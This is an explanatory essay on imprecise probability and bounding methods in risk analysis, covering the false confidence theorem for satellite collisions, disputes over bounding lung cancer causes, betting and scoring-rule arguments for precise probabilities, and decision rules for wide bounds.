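Operators know not to take these collision probabilities literally. A NASA group treats any probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and his co-authors calculate that this threshold catches 91% of impending head-on collisions when the error is ten times the two objects' combined radius, 65% when it is twenty times, and none when it is more than about 34 times.

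"Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem" traces the problem to the rule that probabilities add up to 1. An analyst with poor data has little reason to believe either that two satellites will collide or that they will miss, but a low probability of collision forces a high probability of a miss.

Their false confidence theorem generalises this. Suppose we use data to produce a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, and the distribution has no infinitely tall spikes. Then for any level of belief below 100%, and any frequency below 100%, some false claim will receive at least that much belief at least that often. The proof takes a tiny region around the true value. Since the distribution has a limited height, it can put only a tiny probability on that region, so nearly all the probability goes to the false claim that the value lies outside it.

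The theorem can apply without misleading anyone. For example, if a man's height is 180.00001 cm, any sensible distribution based on a tape measure will give a very high probability to the false claim that his height is not between 180.00000 and 180.00002 cm. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check case by case whether the affected claims matter in practice. Ferson said in a 2022 talk that many or most probabilistic analyses will be reliable, but that the theorem doesn't identify the unreliable ones. With satellites, the affected claim is that they will miss each other, and whether they will is what the operator wants to know.

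### Replies to the false confidence theorem

One reply is that the fault lies with the prior, the distribution a Bayesian starts from before seeing the data. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) points out that the standard calculation contains a hidden uniform prior, and a poor one, because the search for close approaches has already ruled out most distances. The scale problem also arises here, because a prior that is uniform over positions in a plane is not uniform over distances. It makes a miss by 200 metres ten times as likely as a miss by 20 metres, because the circle of points 200 metres away is ten times as long.

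The two sides also measure success differently. Balch and his co-authors look at the share of impending collisions that the method flags, while a Bayesian looks at the share of approaches like this one that end in a collision. If positions are spread evenly, a computed risk of 1 in 3,000 can be right as an average over such approaches even though the threshold misses every collision among them.

Practitioners have mostly kept using the collision probability. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, writing for NASA's collision risk programme, acknowledge that it can create a false sense of safety, but their paper *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* concludes that operators should treat diluted probabilities like any others when deciding whether to move a satellite. One reason for caution about the alternatives is the harm false alarms do. Collisions are very rare,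 and frequent manoeuvres disrupt missions and shorten satellites' lives, so *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* treats false alarms as often the greater concern.

Balch and his co-authors propose drawing a region around each satellite's estimated position and manoeuvring whenever the regions overlap. They calculate that with 99.9% confidence regions, collisions would occur in at most 0.23% of close approaches. But poor data make the regions large, so they will often overlap when there is no danger. In that case, Balch and his co-authors advise collecting more data before deciding, if there is time. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, complain that many proposed replacements for the probability of collision stop at the theory. Even so, Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*,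 warn that this probability rests on a questionable hidden assumption, and that adding it up over many approaches may not give the true long-run frequency of collisions.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), by contrast, think the theorem is a problem only for Bayesians. In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, they recommend a confidence distribution, which looks like a Bayesian distribution but is built so that its intervals contain the true value at the stated rate. They simulated satellites that barely collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2. As the noise grew, the Bayesian calculation gave ever higher confidence in a miss. The confidence distribution gave a miss more than 95% confidence in only about 5% of the simulations. In one example, with an observed distance of 5 and an error of 2.5, the confidence distribution gives a collision 22% confidence, while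 the Bayesian figure is just under 5%.

Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, answered that confidence distributions are safe only for one-sided claims, such as "the distance is more than 2". In their simulation, the true distance was 2, and the confidence distribution regularly gave high confidence to the false claim that the distance was below 1.5 or above 2.5. They conceded that a satellite operator cares only about the one-sided claim, for which confidence distributions work.

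*Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) took the argument further by pointing out that the theorem assumes a distribution without spikes. It therefore doesn't apply to the confidence distribution for the satellites, which has a spike at a distance of exactly zero. But in the example with an observed distance of 5, that distribution puts about 14% on the two satellites passing through exactly the same point, which nobody would believe as a probability. Balch and his co-authors admit that their theorem doesn't answer the old Bayesian complaint that methods with good error rates can give absurd results in particular cases.

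All this helps the case for wide bounds less than it may seem. Balch and his co-authors say that a method has to depart from ordinary probability to avoid false confidence, but that departing from it is not enough. A method that is only slightly imprecise can be almost as misleading, and Martin and colleagues cite a published imprecise method, a "confidence box", that has the same defect. They require that data give a false claim 99% belief at most 1% of the time, 95% belief at most 5% of the time, and so on. A p-box built from an analyst's opinion doesn't meet that standard just by being wide. These error rates also presuppose data that someone could collect again, and the inputs to the hardest risk models often have no data behind them.

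### Why 0.70 and not 0.67 or 0.75?

Bounds must also contain the truth, and in 2004 the journal *Risk Analysis* published a dispute about where they come from. Lung cancer killed about 159,000 Americans in 2000. In *Bounding Poorly Characterized Risks*, Ha-Duong, Casman and Morgan (2004) sought an upper bound on how many of these deaths could be due to poorly understood causes, such as diesel exhaust, silica and nickel. Separate risk estimates for such causes can add up to more deaths than actually occur, so the researchers worked backwards from the known total, using bounds on the share due to each well-studied cause. The preprint, *A Strategy for Bounding Attributable Risk*, gives the details.

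| Cause | Share of lung cancer deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking, active and passive | 70 to 95% | The researchers' judgment, alongside an estimate of 83% from government figures |
| Radon in homes | 2 to 21% | A 95% confidence interval from a National Research Council committee |
| Asbestos | 1 to 5% | Several rough estimates in the same region |
| All other environmental causes | 0 to 3.2% | Calculated from the rows above |

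They offered the 3.2% ceiling as a reality check. Two associations of air quality officials had projected 1,787 cancers a year from diesel exhaust. That is about 1% of lung cancer deaths, so the projection passed. A projection above the ceiling would have been a reason to re-examine its assumptions.

Greenland asked what the 0.70 meant. If the researchers were completely certain that smoking causes more than 70% of the deaths, were they also certain of 75%, and if so, why not use that? If they were not certain of 70%, were they certain of 67%? No estimate they cited came close to 0.70. He concluded that the figure was largely digit preference, the habit of choosing round numbers. He suggested that in a society that counted in twelves, they would have picked 8/12 (0.67) or 9/12 (0.75).

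He thought the choice mattered because the calculation depends on the remainder after accounting for smoking. Moving the limit from 0.70 to 0.67 raises the largest possible remainder from 30% to 33%. If an analyst assumed a uniform distribution between the limits, the average remainder would rise from 17.5% to 19%, half as large an increase. Greenland described the bounding method as, in effect, placing half the probability on each endpoint. That is unfair, since stating an interval doesn't specify how probability is distributed within it, but he was right that the result depends on the endpoints.

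He also objected that the method assumed exposures to smoke, radon and asbestos are independent, although unhealthy habits, homes and jobs tend to go together, and that it excluded interactions among three or more causes for lack of information about them. He also criticized the researchers for treating their ceiling as a standard for judging other studies, when a conflict with another study might just as well mean that the ceiling was wrong.

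Casman, Ha-Duong and Morgan (2004), in *Response to Sander Greenland's Critique of Bounding Analysis*, replied that Greenland had missed the point. They meant bounding for cases where the data cannot support a standard risk assessment and the aim is to get "into the right ballpark", not as a rival to the standard method. A bound, they wrote, is the highest or lowest share that an expert believes a cause could have, not a confidence interval. The lower bound of 0.70 was below the published estimates because a lower bound is supposed to be. The numbers were only an illustration, and the team had begun interviewing experts, who gave different ones. At the end, the team asked each expert to review all the bounds and reconsider any that deserved less confidence than the others. One expert, the director of a major research group, phoned colleagues during the interview to have them check data.

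This answers part of the criticism. A bound can be useful without a percentage, and engineers often reason from rough limits. But to give "the highest value you believe it could be", an expert still has to decide how implausible a value must be before ruling it out, and two experts with the same opinions could choose different cutoffs. The example also blurs the reply's distinction, because its bounds for radon are a 95% confidence interval, which by design misses the true value some of the time.

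The ranges in the table also don't imply the 3.2% figure. Smoking could cause 70% of the deaths, radon 2% and asbestos 1%, all within the bounds. That would leave 27% for everything else, including the 1% or so that the researchers counted as spontaneous. They reached a much lower figure by treating the two ends of each range as fixed shares, one for deaths certainly due to the cause and one for deaths to which it might have contributed. They then chose among the remaining possibilities using a rule they described as a form of Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. Greenland had been unable to find where that principle entered. The researchers replied that it guided the optimisation, and that their newer, simpler method no longer needs it. So a bounding analysis can also give a sharp answer that depends on an assumption the evidence doesn't support.

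### How often ranges miss

Casman and colleagues accept that experts may be overconfident. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges that they were 98% sure would contain various facts and figures, the truth fell outside about 40% of the ranges instead of 2%. The students were guessing about matters outside their field, but specialists are overconfident too. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined old measurements of the speed of light and other physical constants and found that physicists had often stated error margins that were too small.

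Experts can also all make the same mistake. Greenland complains that epidemiologists often take a series of studies without statistically significant results as evidence that there is no effect, when each study was too small to detect one. Ten experts who all made this mistake would give similar bounds, and their agreement would look reassuring.

Probability bounds analysis guarantees its output bounds only if every input is right, so small failure rates add up. If each of ten input ranges has a 90% chance of containing the truth, and the misses are independent, the chance that all ten contain it is 35%. If the dependence between misses is unknown, that chance could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. The output bounds may still contain the truth when an input range misses, because they allow for the worst values of all the other inputs at once, but this is no longer guaranteed.

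Precise distributions based on the same experts would also be wrong, and Greenland says the problems he describes affect elicited probabilities too. One advantage of a long-tailed distribution is that it gives some probability to values the expert thought very unlikely, whereas an interval rules out everything beyond its ends.

As a partial remedy, Ferson and his co-authors suggest replacing each limit that comes from observation, rather than from physics or mathematics, with its own confidence interval. The resulting box is wider and more likely to contain the truth, though still not certain to. The limits on the concentration in the wells are firmer because they follow from physics and chemistry, but few inputs have limits like that. For the other inputs, widening the bounds makes premise 3 easier to defend and premise 4 harder.

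### Is the vacuous answer a myth?

*Why it's necessary*, a page on the website of Applied Biomathematics, the company where Ferson developed much of his work, describes two myths about prediction. One is that a result is reliable because a computer prints it to 7 or 14 decimal places. The other, which the page calls "pernicious", is that a full accounting of uncertainty would "blow up" into a conclusion that excludes nothing. The page is partly a sales pitch, since it recommends software that does such analyses automatically and the company sells risk software under the name RAMAS.

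The page lists failed predictions, the most striking of which is NASA's estimate that a space shuttle flight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophic failure, when the observed rate was about 1 in 70. That is good evidence that precise figures can be badly overconfident. But the list also includes the loss of a Mars probe because engineers confused metric and English units, which has nothing to do with the choice between distributions and bounds. None of the examples shows whether a full accounting would have produced an informative answer.

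To know that a newly discovered asteroid will not hit the Earth, astronomers must allow for every possible error in the data and the model. The resulting bounds on its path could be enormous and still rule out a collision, as long as the Earth lies outside them.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Ferson and his co-authors got a usefully narrow sum from four loosely known quantities. They also argue that only a handful of inputs usually matter much in a risk model, so caution about each one is unlikely to add up to an absurd result. Yet they admit that their bounds on the variance of a sum are often too wide to be useful. Iskandar had to assume a median for the infection rate in his herd model to avoid a vacuous result. The web page itself describes a patient whose test result has gone missing, and whose chance of having the disease could then be anything from 0 to 1. The fear of a vacuous answer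 is therefore justified for some models and not for others, and the analyst usually has to do the calculation to find out which.

In a 2021 talk called "Say what?", Ferson himself took a milder position. He said ordinary probability may handle many, perhaps most, practical calculations well, and he would keep the other methods for cases in which the analyst can't specify the probabilities. But those cases also have the loosest inputs, so they are the most likely to produce vacuous outputs.

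### What the guarantee requires

The output bounds contain the truth if the model and the input bounds are both right, and either can be wrong. The lung cancer calculation treated exposure to each pollutant as yes or no. The satellite regions achieve their low collision rate only if tracking errors follow a bell curve and have no consistent bias, and Balch and his co-authors say that this can fail for predictions made too far ahead. Widening the input bounds does not protect against a formula that leaves out a cause of failure.

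A precise analysis depends on the same model as the bounds, and sometimes on the same input limits. It also needs a distribution shape for every input and a complete description of how the inputs vary together. Bounds that allow for every shape and dependence contain any precise answer computed from the same model and limits. The precise answer is no better supported than such bounds if the model or limits are wrong. When both are right, the bounds contain the true answer, but the precise answer may still be wrong because it relies on a shape or dependence that nobody had evidence for.

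## The case that uncertainty should be stated as one probability

A Bayesian can accept that nobody had evidence for the shape of a distribution and still think the analyst should state one. The oldest reason is Bruno de Finetti's argument that people whose stated probabilities break the rules of probability theory will agree to bets that are certain to lose them money.

Suppose a bookmaker must set prices for two tickets, one that pays 1 if a dam fails this year and one that pays 1 if it does not. A gambler chooses whether to buy or sell each ticket, and the bookmaker must trade at the stated price. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, illustrate the argument with prices of 0.6 and 0.7. The gambler sells the bookmaker both tickets for 1.3. Exactly one ticket pays, so the bookmaker loses 0.3 whether or not the dam fails. If the prices add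 up to less than 1, the gambler buys both tickets and the bookmaker again loses either way.

De Finetti proved that a bookmaker is safe from a sure loss exactly when the ticket prices are the tickets' expected values under some probability distribution. If a ticket pays 1 when an event happens and nothing otherwise, its expected value is the probability of that event. So a bookmaker who wants to avoid a sure loss must price every ticket as if they had one probability for each event.

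### Two prices instead of one

The proof relies on the rule that the bookmaker must buy and sell at the same price. The statistician Cedric Smith relaxed this rule, and so did Walley. In the earlier example, a person would buy the ticket on an event at 0.1 and sell it at 0.4. Selling that ticket at 0.4 is equivalent to buying the opposite ticket at 0.6, and buying it at 0.1 is equivalent to selling the opposite ticket at 0.9. A gambler who sells this person both tickets therefore receives 0.7 and has to pay out 1, while a gambler who buys both pays 1.3 and collects 1. The person with two prices gains 0.3 from either trade.

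Some ranges lead to a sure loss. Seidenfeld and his co-authors give several sets of ranges for three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen.

| Range for each of the three outcomes | Cost of buying all three tickets | Income from selling all three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.80 | 1.65 | 2.40 | Sure loss of 0.65 as a buyer |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | Safe |
| 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.90 | Sure loss of 0.10 as a seller |

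A person who sets separate buying and selling prices for each bet avoids a sure loss if at least one probability distribution fits inside all of their price ranges. The betting argument therefore shows that such a distribution must exist, but not that anyone has to choose it.

Walley's reply succeeds, but it also protects people who give uninformative ranges. Someone with the vacuous range from 0 to 1 buys only at 0 and sells only at 1, so they can't lose. Seidenfeld and colleagues add that a person can announce a wider range than their true one to get better prices and still be coherent. A single price doesn't guarantee honesty either. A bookmaker who considers 0.50 fair but expects the gambler to value the ticket at 0.75 can announce 0.70 and hope to sell.

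Defenders of precision can answer that people eventually have to choose. An official either reinforces the dam or doesn't, and a strict behaviourist would take that choice as evidence of a preference. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that being undecided differs from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two bets will take whichever one comes with an extra penny, while someone who can't compare them may still be undecided. A forced choice therefore doesn't show that the person had an exact probability all along. The philosopher Adam Elga objects to ranges on the basis that people should never turn down a sure gain, which is a stronger requirement than avoiding a sure loss.

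### A penalty that makes honesty pay

De Finetti later preferred an argument without a gambler. A forecaster states a probability p for an event and pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Meteorologists call this the Brier score, and lower is better. A forecaster who really believes the probability is q expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

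The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only if p = q. Someone who believes that the chance of rain is 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 50%, and 0.33 for saying 90%. A score like this one is called strictly proper because forecasters always do best by stating exactly what they believe. Penalizing the distance between the forecast and the outcome can seem sensible too, but it isn't strictly proper, because the same forecaster would do best to say 100%.

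The bookmaker's mistake also shows up in the Brier score. With forecasts of 0.6 that the dam fails and 0.7 that it doesn't, the total penalty is 0.65 if it fails and 0.45 if it holds. Forecasts of 0.45 and 0.55 would have lowered the penalty by 0.045 in either case. De Finetti proved that a set of forecasts is open to a sure loss through betting exactly when some other set gets a better Brier score whatever happens.

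The philosopher James Joyce turned this into an argument about belief. Critics had objected that losing money, a practical problem, doesn't show that a belief is unreasonable. Joyce treats the penalty as a measure of how far a belief is from the truth, so incoherent beliefs are needlessly inaccurate.

### Why a range is hard to score

Bayesians can ask how anyone would score a forecast of "50 to 70%". Seidenfeld and his co-authors consider scoring the end of the range that turns out closer to the truth. Another option is to score the end that turns out further away.

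| Forecast of rain | Closer end: rain | Closer end: dry | Further end: rain | Further end: dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50 to 70% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0 to 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the score uses the end of the range closer to the outcome, the vacuous forecast of "0 to 100%" gets a perfect score every time. If it uses the further end, "exactly 60%" beats "50 to 70%" whatever the outcome, so forecasters have no reason to report a range. Seidenfeld and his co-authors use the closer end but compare a forecast only with rivals that are at least as precise, which stops the vacuous forecast from winning automatically.

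They also proved, in this paper and its 2012 journal version, that no score for ranges can be strictly proper if it is a single number that varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose a score agrees with the Brier score on precise forecasts and gives "50 to 70%" a penalty of 0.16 if it rains. "Exactly 60%" also gets 0.16 if it rains, and it gets 0.36 if it stays dry. If the range gets 0.36 or more when it stays dry, a forecaster who holds the range loses nothing by reporting 60% instead. If the range gets less than 0.36, a forecaster who believes exactly 60% does better by reporting the range. Either way, one of these forecasters has no incentive to report honestly. Changing the range's penalty wouldn't help, because for any penalty from 0 to 1, some precise forecast gets the same penalty if it rains.

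The theorem does not show that precise forecasts are more accurate, since the range may score better. It also applies only to ranges for a probability, not to ranges for a measured quantity such as a concentration. If an analyst says a concentration is between 0 and 10 micrograms, one well with 12 micrograms proves the analyst wrong.

Miriam Schoenfield (2017) argued in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* that, given plausible conditions on how to measure accuracy, people who care only about accuracy are never required to have imprecise beliefs, and that it is hard to see why they would even be permitted to. If weak evidence calls for a range of probabilities, as defenders of imprecision hold, then rationality must involve something besides accuracy. Many defenders would accept this, because their argument is that people should not claim more than the evidence supports.

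In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) answer the impossibility theorem by rejecting a condition they call strict immodesty, which requires rational people to regard their own belief as the only rational one. If Jules thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 and Jim thinks it is 0.901, Jules must consider Jim irrational. The same conflict would arise between ranges of 85 to 95% and 84.99 to 95%. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler require only that people not regard their own belief as irrational, and they describe all the scores that meet this milder condition. Joyce would instead drop the requirement that a single number can measure accuracy, while Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report that Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb would rather drop imprecise beliefs.

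The milder condition seems reasonable for beliefs, but it gives up much of what makes the Brier score useful to someone who pays for forecasts. Under it, an expert whose honest range is 20 to 60% could report a different range without expecting a worse score.

### Scores that depend on a decision

Seidenfeld and his colleagues kept the incentive to report honestly by making the score a list of numbers, compared in order like letters when alphabetizing words. Their score is strictly proper for forecasters who follow a particular rule for choosing with a credal set, such as picking the option with the best worst-case expected result. Later proposals also involve a decision.

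Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, define good imprecise forecasts relative to a model of the data and a decision problem. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 60% of the days for which they forecast a 60% chance of rain. The paper shows that the goals of doing well on a proper score and being calibrated align for precise forecasts but can conflict for imprecise ones.

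*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves an easy-to-follow version of the impossibility result. The proof requires an honest report to be at least as good as any other under every probability in the forecaster's range. The vacuous range, from 0% to 100%, includes certainty that it will rain and certainty that it won't, so reporting it must score at least as well as reporting "60%" in both cases. But a forecaster who believes exactly 60% must expect to do at least as well by reporting "60%" as by reporting the vacuous range. Both conditions can hold only if the two reports always get the same score. The same reasoning applies to other reports, so any scoring rule that meets the requirement gives every forecast the same score.

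Singh and colleagues propose paying forecasters a share of what the decision maker gains by acting on the forecast. If the forecaster knows that the decision maker will act on the midpoint, "20 to 60%", "30 to 50%" and "exactly 40%" all earn the same. So the decision maker draws the weights for the two ends of the range at random after receiving the report. If the draw puts three-quarters of the weight on the lower end, "20 to 60%" becomes 30% and "30 to 50%" becomes 35%, and the two reports can lead to different decisions. They prove that forecasters then do best by reporting honestly.

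This works only if forecasters evaluate their own payments with the same weights. When the draw produces 30%, the forecaster has to evaluate the payment as if the chance of rain were 30%. A forecaster who evaluated every draw as if the chance were 40% would do best to report exactly 40%. The decision maker also needs enough options for different probabilities to lead to different choices. If the only options are to reinforce the dam or leave it alone, many ranges will earn the same payment.

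Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, use ordinary strictly proper scores to elicit credal sets and compare three decision rules for doing so. Their methods cover sets with gaps. Such a set makes sense in Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's example of a coin from a factory whose coins land heads either a quarter or three-quarters of the time.

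Bayesians can fairly count it against ranges that scoring them needs an agreed decision rule, a list of numbers or a random draw, while the Brier score works without anyone knowing what the forecast is for. But a strictly proper score only gives people a reason to report the probability they have. If someone has no exact probability for the dam's failure, writing one down and having it scored doesn't make the number any better supported.

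### The Sandia challenge problem

In their 2004 paper *Probability is perfect, but we can't elicit it perfectly*, O'Hagan and Oakley think that people have probabilities and that the difficulty is in eliciting them. The paper came out of the 2002 workshop that Sandia National Laboratories held in Albuquerque. According to a technical note from DSTO, Australia's defence science organisation, Sandia was looking for better ways to carry a mixture of variation and ignorance through equations.

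Six of the challenge problems concerned the formula y = (a + b)^a. In the simplest of these, the solver knows only that a lies between 0.1 and 1 and b between 0 and 1. *Representation and Problem Solving with Distribution Envelope Determination (DEnv)* (Berleant and Zhang, 2004) gives a range for y of 0.69 to 2.

Setting both inputs to 1 gives the upper limit. For the lower limit, b must be 0, since a larger b always raises y. That leaves a^a, which is smallest when a is about 0.37. An analyst who tries only the ends of the ranges gets 0.79 to 2, which excludes some possible values. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives 0.1 to 2, which is too wide, because it treats the two appearances of a as separate quantities, as it did with x − x.

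A Bayesian needs a distribution for a and b. The following table uses independent uniform distributions, as many risk analysts would.

| Question about y | Only the ranges known | Uniform and independent |
|---|---|---|
| Where does y lie? | 0.69 to 2 | 0.77 to 1.59, with 90% probability |
| Chance that y exceeds 1 | 0 to 100% | 55% |
| Chance that y exceeds 1.5 | 0 to 100% | 8% |

If a component failed whenever y exceeded 1.5, the Bayesian could give a probability of failure, but the interval analyst could not. That probability would depend on the Bayesian's assumptions, including how a and b are related. The chance that y exceeds 1 shows this, since y exceeds 1 whenever a + b does. If b fell steadily from the top of its range to the bottom as a rose from the bottom to the top, that chance would be 100% instead of 55%, even though both distributions would still be uniform.

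People who prefer bounds also had to use judgment on the harder versions. In one, four equally credible sources say that b lies between 0.6 and 0.8, between 0.4 and 0.85, between 0.2 and 0.9, and between 0 and 1. Berleant and Zhang rightly complain that the organisers' phrase "equally credible" is ambiguous. They give each source a probability of 25%, which means y has at most a 25% chance of exceeding 1.9. But if all four sources are right, b must lie between 0.6 and 0.8, and y can't exceed 1.8. If only one of them has to be right, y could be anywhere from 0.69 to 2, and the chance of exceeding 1.9 is unknown.

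The formula illustrates why O'Hagan and Oakley called the problems unrealistic. The letters a and b don't stand for anything, so nobody can have background knowledge about them. A hydrologist who gives limits for a river's peak flow can usually also say whether a value near the middle is more plausible than one near the ends. Greenland makes much the same point about epidemiologists.

This is a good objection to the problems but a weaker one to bounds. If the hydrologist can add a median or a most likely value, the analyst can use it to narrow the p-box. And some inputs come with little more than limits, like the concentration in the unsampled wells or the infection rate in Iskandar's herd model.

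### Uncertainty about the expert's distribution

O'Hagan and Oakley's probability model for imprecise statements treats the imprecision as something the analyst doesn't know about the expert. *Prior elicitation and evaluation of imprecise judgements for Bayesian analysis*, by Daneshkhah, Hosseinian-Far and colleagues, extends a method of this kind that Oakley and O'Hagan developed. The expert distributes gaming chips, say 20, among bins that represent ranges of the unknown quantity. Each chip is then worth 5%, so the expert can state a probability of 20% by putting four chips in a bin but can't express 18% or 21%.

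The analyst assumes the expert has a true distribution and starts with a probability distribution over the curves it could follow. The starting guess is roughly bell-shaped, but the method allows any smooth departure from it. The analyst then updates this guess with the expert's stated probabilities, treating each one as the true probability plus a random error. The average of the many possible curves that result is the best estimate of the expert's distribution, and their spread represents what the analyst still doesn't know about it.

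A second-order distribution is a distribution over distributions. Daneshkhah and colleagues think one based on a random error with a bell-shaped distribution improves on Walley's upper and lower probabilities, because an expert who can't give one exact number can't give two exact limits either. The expert may also feel that the middle of a range describes their opinion better than the ends do. The bell-shaped error allows for this and doesn't impose a hard limit.

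But a second-order distribution needs justification too. The analyst has to decide how large the errors are and how they are distributed, and Daneshkhah and his co-authors concede that a bell curve can be a strong assumption. The analyst also has to choose starting distributions for how smooth the expert's curve is and how far it may depart from a bell shape. They warn that the result may be sensitive to some of these choices and recommend checking. A critic who asks for the evidence behind a precise distribution can also ask for the evidence behind each of these choices. A third-order distribution that expressed doubt about them would need the same justification.

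The method also assumes that the expert has a true distribution. Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended imprecise probability, distinguished an exact belief that a person can't fully access from a belief that isn't exact. Better questions can help with the first. But if a geologist has never formed a view on whether a fault under the dam is more likely to slip in the next decade than a coin is to land heads six times in a row, adding more chips won't reveal one. How often experts are in this position is partly a psychological question, and the answer probably varies between inputs.

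Uncertainty about a probability makes no difference to the probability of a single event. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities*, a study of a medical expert system, cites a proof by David Spiegelhalter and Steffen Lauritzen that a program diagnosing one patient should ignore the uncertainty about its probabilities and use the mean of each one.

### When the analyst is not the one deciding

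In *Risk Analysis* in 2010, Terje Aven considered the complaint that probability gives overly precise results when knowledge is poor. He argued that this complaint depends on the view that a risk assessment should report the true risk. If an assessment instead describes the analysts' own uncertainty, he thought, intervals often fail to give decision makers the support they need. Warner North's commentary in the same journal, *Probability Theory and Consistent Reasoning*, defended probability as the way to reason consistently.

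By 2014 Aven had become more critical of relying on probability alone. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, reject "probability is perfect" as a general claim. They accept it when the same person assesses the risk and makes the decision, because that person's judgment enters both steps. But usually experts assess the risk and politicians decide. A politician who receives only a probability can't tell whether it comes from good data and well-tested models or from a guess.

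An ordinary coin and a process that nobody has observed both get a probability of 50%, although people know far more about the coin. Dennis Lindley suggested writing the probabilities as 100/200 and 1/2, respectively, to show the difference in confidence. But this notation takes two numbers, as Flage and colleagues point out, and so does an interval.

They are equally critical of intervals. Suppose an unknown quantity must be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. A precise distribution requires four probabilities, since the fifth follows from the others. Intervals require up to ten bounds. An analyst who finds it arbitrary to give the value 3 a probability of 0.3 may find "between 0.2 and 0.5" just as arbitrary, and now has two arbitrary numbers instead of one. In their experience, assessors need a lot of training to think in intervals, and many wonder what they gain from it.

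Those who favor a single probability also question the common advice to use probability only when there is enough data. With unlimited data, the analyst would know the true frequency and wouldn't need a distribution to express ignorance about it. Anyone giving this advice would have to say how much data is enough to justify a distribution but too little to make it unnecessary, and nobody has given a general answer.

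For poorly understood risks, they advise keeping exact probabilities and adding a description of the knowledge behind them. They consider that knowledge weak if, for example, data are missing, experts disagree or the assumptions are strong simplifications. Analysts should also test how much each assumption affects the results. If a model of a process plant assumes that leaking gas ignites at once, analysts should recalculate the expected deaths for a delay of, say, 30 seconds.

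This tells the politician how far to trust a figure but not how far off it could be. An analyst could report "a 10% chance of failure, based on weak knowledge" whether or not they thought 30% was plausible. A test like the one with the gas leak helps, but only for the alternatives the analyst thinks to try.

Flage and his co-authors do recommend intervals as a supplement when the experts' information comes in a suitable form. They describe one case in which bounds have a clear advantage. Suppose experts agree on how likely a dam is to fail at each flood level, from 1% for the smallest flood they consider possible to 30% for the largest, but disagree about how likely the different floods are. They can't agree on one probability of failure, but they can all accept that it lies between 1% and 30% without adopting a colleague's view of the floods.

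## What can be decided from a wide bound

Whether bounds of 1% and 30% on a dam's failure are any use depends on what an official could do about the dam and what that would cost. Suppose a protective measure costs C and would save a loss of L if the dam were otherwise going to fail. If the probability of failure is p, the measure saves pL on average, so it is worth its cost when

p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the break-even probability. A bound informs a choice if the same option is best at every probability inside it, which here means the whole range lies on one side of C/L.

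Suppose lowering the reservoir costs 1 million and would save 1 billion in damage. The break-even probability is 0.001. Bounds of 0.01 and 0.9 settle this choice, because even the lower one is ten times the break-even probability. Reinforcing the dam would save the same 1 billion but costs 50 million, so its break-even probability is 0.05. The range from 0.04 to 0.06 is less than a fortieth as wide, but it doesn't settle this choice because it includes 0.05. Width alone therefore doesn't determine whether a bound is useful. Only the vacuous range, from 0 to 1, settles no choice whose break-even probability is between 0 and 1.

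Width does affect how much a mistake can cost. If the official skips the reinforcement and the probability is really 0.06, the mistake costs 10 million on average (60 million in expected damage, less the 50 million saved). Reinforcing when the probability is 0.04 wastes the same amount. With bounds of 0.01 and 0.9, mistakenly skipping the reinforcement could cost as much as 850 million on average. So the official can at least learn from a narrow bound around the break-even probability that the choice matters little.

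The break-even probability can be uncertain too. If reinforcement costs 30 to 80 million and would save 0.5 to 2 billion, the break-even probability is between 0.015 and 0.16, and a bound is sure to settle the choice only if it lies entirely above or below that range. The calculation also assumes that losing 1 billion is exactly a thousand times as bad as losing 1 million, and a small country might disagree with that assumption.

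### Four rules for an unsettled choice

When the best option depends on which probability within the bound is used, the decision maker needs a further rule. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several such rules on one example, in which a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70% and a person must choose one of six options.

| Option | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Expected payoff at 28% | Expected payoff at 70% |
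|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Interval dominance gives each option a range of expected payoffs and rejects an option if its highest expected payoff is below another option's lowest. It rejects only option 4, whose expected payoff is at most 2.30, because option 5 always yields 2.35.

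Maximality compares options at the same probability of heads and rejects an option if some single alternative has a higher expected payoff at every probability in the range. Option 1 has a higher expected payoff than option 6 whenever the chance of heads is below 75%, so maximality rejects option 6 as well as option 4. Interval dominance doesn't reject option 6, because the two options' ranges of expected payoffs overlap almost completely. It mistakenly lets one unknown probability take different values for different options, just as the interval calculation of x − x lets x take two different values.

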